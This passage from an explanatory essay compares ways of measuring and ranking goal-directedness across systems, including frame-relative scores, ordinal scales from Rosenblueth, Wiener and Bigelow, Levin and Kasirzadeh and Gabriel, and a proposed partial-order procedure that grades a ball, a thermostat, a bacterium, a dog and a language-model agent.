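Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency has to be relative to one. They describe their argument as philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

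The examples show that observers have to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good, although Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary. If an experimenter turns the broken thermostat's dial to 15, it still heats the room to 20, which counts against describing it as a device that keeps the room at the temperature people set. No experiment on the rock could support the idea that it wants to convince people of anything. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well those frames predict and explain, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

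### What temperature and speed have

A quantity can be measured even if its value depends on the frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 50 metres per second, their speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 51 relative to the ground. Both figures are valid measurements, though neither is the single real speed. Temperature can also be measured, although its values depend on conventions about where to put zero and how large to make a degree.

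These quantities have several features that goal-directedness mostly lacks, including rules for converting between frames. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure for the passenger into the other, and a simple formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Goal-directedness has such rules only in the simplest cases. If a mouse chooses between two paths and does better than chance, anyone who knows P can calculate MEG. With more paths or steps of different sizes, P alone no longer determines MEG. No rule converts a score for seeking cheddar into a score for seeking cheese, because the cheddar score does not record how often the mouse chose brie.

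Temperature also has fixed points that anyone can reproduce, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water at a given pressure. Goal-directedness arguably has one, at zero: P, MEG, Everitt and colleagues' ratio and Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency are all zero for a system that behaves randomly. These metrics have no common upper point. Depending on the metric, the top of the scale may be perfect movement, perfect prediction or the best that a particular system can do, and search efficiency has no fixed maximum.

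The most important gap in measuring goal-directedness is that nobody has found a law about what must be true of two systems because they are equally goal-directed. Temperature has such a law, since two objects at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of. This gives "the same temperature" a meaning that does not depend on any thermometer, so people can discover that a thermometer is wrong. Without a similar law for goal-directedness, researchers whose scores disagree have no independent way to find out which score is better.

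Levin and Resnik offer a practical substitute, which is to judge a description by how much it lets an engineer achieve with how little intervention. They accept that detecting agency depends on the observer, but call it empirical because experiments can show which description works. They cite experiments in which a 24-hour treatment led an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half. In their view, treating the cells as able to pursue a goal helped because the researchers did not have to direct each step. This test can favour one description over another for a given purpose, although an engineer with other aims or better tools might prefer a different one.

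Researchers can agree more easily within a frame. Bourrat and Barron, for example, test whether something is even a candidate for having goals by fixing an environment and asking whether the thing could maintain itself and reproduce if moved to a random place there. A human gene fails because it needs a particular position among the cell's copying machinery. Some retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, pass because they encode the proteins they need. Others pass only when those proteins are already present. Researchers who fix the same environment should reach the same verdicts, though a different environment would change some of them.

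Bourrat and Barron admit that their choice of environment is partly arbitrary, and compare it to a familiar problem in probability. A 60-year-old smoker can be grouped with all 60-year-olds or only with those who smoke, and the chance of dying within a year differs between the two groups. Insurers deal with this by agreeing on which groups to use. Two laboratories could likewise agree on the bacterium's goal, the time between readings and how to measure distance, and should then get similar values of P.

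Such an agreement would make the scores consistent without making them accurate, since both laboratories would give a P of 1 to a ball sinking through syrup. The agreement also covers only systems that fit the frame, so it helps less with comparing a bacterium to a person. Bourrat and Barron consider using one very broad environment for everything, which would allow comparisons between any two kinds of thing. They suspect that this may not be feasible, and that it would at least require much more sophisticated concepts than theirs.

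## How to place systems on a relative qualitative scale

On a relative qualitative scale, a dog can rank above a thermostat without anyone having to say how far above. Such a scale avoids some, but not all, of the problems with numerical scores.

### The argument for ranking

The case for ranking systems instead of scoring them has four premises:

1. Informed people agree on many comparisons. Most would place a thermostat below a dog and a dog below a person, whatever their theory of goal-directedness.
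2. Numerical scores are more precise than the evidence allows. The same simulated walker can have a persistence of 0.04 or 0.79, depending on how often an observer records its position.
3. Many decisions require only an order. Someone choosing between two search robots wants to know which one keeps looking when a door is shut, not whether it is 1.3 times as goal-directed.
4. An order is a weaker claim than a set of amounts, so the evidence can be good enough for the order even if it isn't good enough for the amounts.

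If all four are true, anyone comparing very different systems should rank them and leave out the numbers.

People seem to agree on how to rank systems that are far apart in goal-directedness, but less so on closer ones. Many would rank a bacterium above a thermostat, but an engineer might reply that the thermostat holds its target much more tightly. Even when people agree, they may be ranking intelligence instead, since thermostat, bacterium, dog and person is also the order of increasing intelligence. A better test would use pairs in which the more intelligent system may be less goal-directed. For example, a tick can cling to a grass stem for weeks until an animal brushes past, while a clever student may abandon an essay in an afternoon. Someone who ranks the student higher without hesitation may be judging intelligence rather than goal-directedness.

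Evidence that undermines the numbers can also undermine the order, so the second premise needs care. In an earlier example, one of two walkers scored higher at short recording intervals and lower at long ones, so ranking them would have given different orders at different intervals. A ranking is safer than a number only if it stays the same under reasonable changes in the method of measurement.

Existing practice supports the claim that ranking systems in order is often enough. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and regulators have used the levels to tailor their guidance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents so that oversight can depend on autonomy. A regulator can require more checks at level 4 than at level 2 without knowing whether level 4 is twice as autonomous.

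### Scales based on prediction and persuasion

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 classification of behaviour works as an early ordinal scale. Each level adds a requirement:

| Behaviour | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None; the energy comes from outside | A thrown stone |
| Active, without purpose | The object supplies the energy | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | It aims at a goal | A snake striking at a frog |
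| With feedback, without prediction | Signals from the goal correct it along the way | A bloodhound following a trail |
| First-order prediction | It aims at where the goal will be | A cat running to intercept a mouse |
| Higher-order prediction | It predicts several things at once | A person throwing a stone at a moving target |

A ball in a bowl belongs at the bottom of the scale, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. A thermostat and a bacterium rank equally, since both respond to feedback and neither predicts where its goal will be. The scale grades behaviours, so one animal can appear at several levels. For example, a dog predicts where its goal will be when it runs to catch a ball, but not when it follows a scent.

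The biologist Michael Levin orders systems by what it takes to influence them, an idea he developed in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). In *Against mind blindness*, he lists the means in order: rewiring the hardware, cybernetics, rewards and punishments, and psychoanalysis. In Levin and Resnik's examples, only physical intervention changes what a clock does, while rewards can train dogs, horses and mice, and arguments can persuade people.

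Levin treats a claim about a system's agency as a claim about which tools will work on it, and accepts that this depends on the observer. A system can therefore move up the scale when someone discovers a new way to influence it. For example, gene networks can learn to respond to a previously neutral stimulus, much as Pavlov's dogs did. Before anyone tried to train these networks, they would have ranked with the systems that only rewiring can change.

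The ordering works best if systems that respond to a sophisticated kind of influence also respond to the simpler kinds. Language models don't fit this pattern neatly. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, they responded to encouragement but not to the offer of a reward, although developers do use rewards to train such models.

### What Levin and Resnik propose

Levin and Resnik build this ordering into a broader account of goal-directedness in biology and other domains. They hold that pursuing a goal comes in degrees and does not require that success be possible. For example, a political organisation can pursue a just society that it will never fully achieve.

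One proposal lists 26 traits, starting with persistence and plasticity and ending with morality, with learning, planning, delayed gratification, language and consciousness in between. An agent's degree of intelligence corresponds "roughly" to how many of these traits it has. The proposal treats goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept, meaning that its instances share overlapping features but no single set of features defines it.

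They reject both always placing a system as low as is plausible and readily seeing minds everywhere. They also hold that researchers have to disturb a system, not just watch it, to find out what it can do. This requirement is stricter than Lee and McShea's, whose persistence score needs no record of individual disturbances.

Levin and Resnik list Lee and McShea's 2020 paper in their references, but they do not discuss it in the main text of the part that sets out their account. There they do not mention the scores P and Q, criticise numerical measurement or argue that ranking should replace it. Their account supports the idea of a spectrum, but it is not an argument for a qualitative scale over a numerical one. Levin also helped to devise a numerical score, the comparison with a random walk that he published with Chis-Ciure, so he does not seem to regard the two approaches as rivals.

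The list of traits is hard to use for ranking because Levin and Resnik give no weights and no rule for comparing systems with different traits. If a crow can delay gratification and a chatbot can reason about numbers, the list does not determine which ranks higher. Some of the traits, such as consciousness, also have no agreed test.

### Scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity is the closest of these to goal-directedness, and it has six levels:

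| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | It pursues no goal, so it is not an agent |
| GC.1 | Pursue a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly |
| GC.4 | Balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives |

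Turning off a light is a simpler goal than finding a life partner or setting the right interest rate for a country. Constraints also make a goal more complex. A drone that must search a wide area while saving energy and avoiding hazards has a more complex goal than one that only has to search.

The levels describe what goals an agent can pursue, not how strongly it pursues them. A capable agent that gives up at the first difficulty could still be at GC.4, while a thermostat that has worked for 30 years remains at GC.1. Raters would also have to decide what "fairly direct" means. The top level combines abilities even though an agent can have one without the other, since an assistant may interpret vague requests well without generating any goals of its own.

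Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale shows how easily arithmetic returns to a scale of levels. They grade how much an agent can change its environment and how consequential that environment is, then combine the two grades in a matrix. Three very different agents all come out at E.3:

- one with constrained impact in the physical world
- one with intermediate impact that reaches the world only through human intermediaries
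- one with comprehensive impact inside a simulation

Agents that can only observe get 0 everywhere in the matrix. The other entries match what you would get by adding one point for each step up in impact and one for each step from simulated to mediated to physical. This treats all the steps as equal, but nobody has shown that they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and note that the weightings may need adjusting.

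Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test (2026) uses levels from 0 to 4. Of its five components, commitment over time is close to persistence, and foresight resembles prediction in the 1943 classification. An agent could foresee a lot but commit to little, so anyone using the test should report the components separately.

### How far down the scale could go

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) covers a continuum from simple dynamical systems to organisms and AI. It proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores information about one.

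The four Lenia creatures that Cool and colleagues studied, which are patterns in a simulated grid world, may belong near the lower end of such a continuum. Because all four live in the same world, the researchers could give them identical tests, but no such test exists for comparing a Lenia creature with a bacterium. Even among the four, the order depends on what the researcher compares, since a creature that reliably avoids regions hidden from it might still recover slowly from a disturbance.

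The existing scales can also contradict one another. The 1943 classification ranks a missile that aims at its target's future position above a bloodhound following a trail. Levin's ordering ranks the dog higher, because people can train it with rewards but have to reprogram the missile.

### A procedure for ranking

One way to handle such conflicts is to grade each dimension separately and rank two systems only when the dimensions don't disagree. The procedure has six steps:

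1. **State what is on the scale.** Specify each system's boundary and the goal under study. Decide on any entry requirement in advance. Levin and Resnik's would admit a thermostat and exclude a piece of granite, while Bourrat and Barron's test of whether something can maintain itself and reproduce would presumably exclude both.
2. **Name the dimensions.** Choose a few that matter for the purpose, and do so before seeing any results.
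3. **Write anchors.** An anchor is a description of what a system must visibly do to earn a grade. "Tries another route when the usual one is blocked" is an anchor, while "shows high flexibility" leaves the rater to guess.
4. **Use matched tests.** Give each system a challenge that plays the same role in its own life, even if the physical details differ.
5. **Have people rate the results blind.** At least two raters should grade the records independently, without knowing which system produced them, and publish how well they agreed.
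6. **Compare the grades.** Rank one system above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each is higher on something, leave the pair unranked.

To make interruption tests comparable across systems, the experimenter should set the length of the interruption as a multiple of the time each system normally needs to reach its goal. An hour is short for a dog but longer than a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. Pausing a language-model agent tests nothing because its records are unchanged when it restarts. Giving it unrelated work in the middle of the task would be a fairer interruption.

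An assistant can keep the raters blind by rewriting each record in neutral terms, such as "met a barrier, turned away, approached from the other side". The assistant should also include some records from a simulated random mover. If the raters give these high grades, the anchors for those grades are too easy to meet.

Raters who use only a few grades will often agree by luck, so their agreement needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, has the same form as Lee and McShea's P:

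kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters give the same grade to 40 of 50 records. Given how often each rater uses each grade, they would agree on 35 per cent by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.69. A high kappa means the grades are consistent but not necessarily accurate, since the raters may share a bias.

The rule in the last step produces a partial order, so the rankings can't form a cycle. If the dog ranks above the bacterium and the bacterium above the ball, the dog ranks above the ball. Adding a dimension can break a tie or make a ranked pair unranked, but it can't reverse a ranking.

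### Five systems compared

The following example uses four dimensions. The test for each is in brackets.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery (push it off course) | Does not return | Returns by its usual response | Tries something else if that response is blocked | Also resumes after a long interruption |
| Information (change or remove the signal) | Uses no signal | Reacts to the present signal | Reacts to how the signal is changing | Acts on something it learned earlier, with the signal gone |
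| New goals (try to redirect it) | Only rebuilding it works | Changing a setting works | Training with rewards works | A description of the goal works |
| Initiative (leave it without instructions) | Waits for a push or a command | Maintains a goal that someone set earlier | Pursues a goal that nobody set | Switches between several such goals as conditions change |

The information test separates the thermostat, which responds to a sensor reading that can be false, from the ball, which responds only to forces. For example, a candle held under the thermostat's sensor will switch off the heating in a cold house.

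These grades come from general knowledge of the five systems, not from an experiment. The language-model agent graded here starts when a user gives it a written task and stops when the task is done.

| System | Recovery | Information | New goals | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bacterium | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
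| Language-model agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Five systems make ten pairs, and the rule ranks six of them. The ball is below all four of the others, and the dog is above both the thermostat and the bacterium. That leaves four unranked pairs:

- **Thermostat and bacterium.** The bacterium is higher on information and initiative, but anyone can give the thermostat a new target by turning a dial.
- **Thermostat and language-model agent.** The agent is higher on three dimensions, but it waits for a task, while the thermostat switches itself on whenever the room gets cold.
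- **Bacterium and language-model agent.** The agent is again higher on three dimensions and lower on initiative.
- **Dog and language-model agent.** The agent takes up new goals from a description, and the dog pursues goals that nobody gave it.

A rater might reasonably give the bacterium a 2 for recovery, because it tumbles and sets off in another direction when something blocks it. That grade would not change any of the ten results. Raters need to resolve a disagreement about a grade only if it affects a ranking.

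The choice of system boundary matters more. Suppose the user gives the agent a standing instruction to keep a website running, and the system includes a timer that wakes the agent every hour. The system's initiative rises to 1, even though the language model has not changed. This places the system above the thermostat and leaves three pairs unranked.

### Objections to ranking

Written anchors can make a ranking look more objective than it is. Raters still have to judge, for example, whether a bacterium's goal counts as one that nobody set, given that natural selection shaped it. The choice of dimensions matters even more. The dog ranks above the language-model agent if the scale omits the new-goals dimension and below it if the scale omits initiative, so someone who wanted either result could get it by choosing which dimension to omit.

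Numerical scores involve the same kinds of judgement, in the choice of goal, distance and weights. The procedure at least puts the judgements in a table, where a critic can dispute them one at a time. It also gives some protection against a skewed choice of dimensions, because keeping both disputed dimensions leaves the dog and the agent unranked instead of ranking them by a hidden weight. This works only if the dimensions are named before anyone grades the systems.

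People may also rank systems by how closely they resemble people. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, by Fields and Levin (2022), describes humans as "intrinsically bad at recognizing intelligence in unfamiliar guises". The paper suggests that if people could sense their own blood chemistry, they would readily recognise the liver and pancreas as competent agents. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that most body tissues lack the eloquent language that might convince an observer of an inner perspective. Language models do produce such language, so raters may place them too high on the scale and organs such as the liver too low.

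Blind rating removes part of this bias, but not the part built into the anchors. The top grade for new goals requires a system to take up a goal from a description, which favours systems that use language. "Takes up a new goal after a single signal" would be more neutral. The tests should also take place where the system operates. For a liver, that means disturbing blood sugar and observing the response, rather than looking for movement. These changes won't make every comparison possible. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) notes that even octopuses and dogs are very hard to compare, because their environments and behaviours differ so much.

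Like any ordinal scale, a ranking can't support averages or rates of change, but a researcher can still count comparisons. Suppose a researcher compares each of ten new robots with each of ten old ones. The new robot ranks higher in 70 of the 100 pairs and lower in 10, and the other 20 pairs are left unranked. These counts support the claim that the new robots usually rank higher. Measuring how much more goal-directed they are, or how fast robots are improving, requires a different kind of scale.

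The partial order may also leave too many pairs unranked to be useful. If grades on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance of one of two systems being higher on all k dimensions would be 1 in 2^(k−1). That is 1 in 8 for four dimensions and 1 in 512 for ten. With a graded version of all 26 of Levin and Resnik's traits, it would be about 1 in 34 million.

Real dimensions are related (animals that remember where food was also tend to find new routes to it), so the true share should be higher. Still, this is a good reason to keep the list short and leave out dimensions that are irrelevant to the purpose. A buyer who will always give an agent its task can drop the initiative dimension, and the language-model agent then ranks above the other four systems. A biologist studying how behaviour evolved might instead drop the new-goals dimension, which would place the bacterium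 above the thermostat. When a pair remains unranked, the grades still show what each system does better, which is often more useful than a ranking.

### Numbers within one setup

Scores are still worth calculating for systems that share a goal and a setting, because grades are too coarse to show some differences. Suppose one strain of *E. coli* makes good moves 52 per cent of the time and another 54 per cent, so that P is 0.04 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Both strains would get the same four grades, but with about 11,000 independent moves from each, the difference would be three times its standard error. Lee and McShea had more than twice that many moves in a single band of their channel, though successive moves were not fully independent.

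With numbers, researchers can also study how behaviour responds to gradual change. An experimenter can steepen a chemical gradient in ten small steps and plot P at each one, whereas grades might show a single jump or no change. Comparing amounts also makes sense when the quantity is well defined. For example, the best engineered minicells advanced up a MeAsp gradient three times as fast as the original strain, a comparison that requires no theory of goal-directedness.

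Some dimensions of a qualitative scale could be measured numerically. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of the goals an AI agent can handle from the length of the tasks it reliably completes, using the effort a person would need as the baseline. However, a task that is twice as long does not necessarily require twice as much goal-directedness.

Scores can also help define the anchors. For example, a system might earn a 1 for recovery only if, at every recording interval tested, its P after a disturbance is higher than in a control run without the goal. The experimenter should publish the counts of good moves alongside the grades so that other researchers can apply a different threshold.
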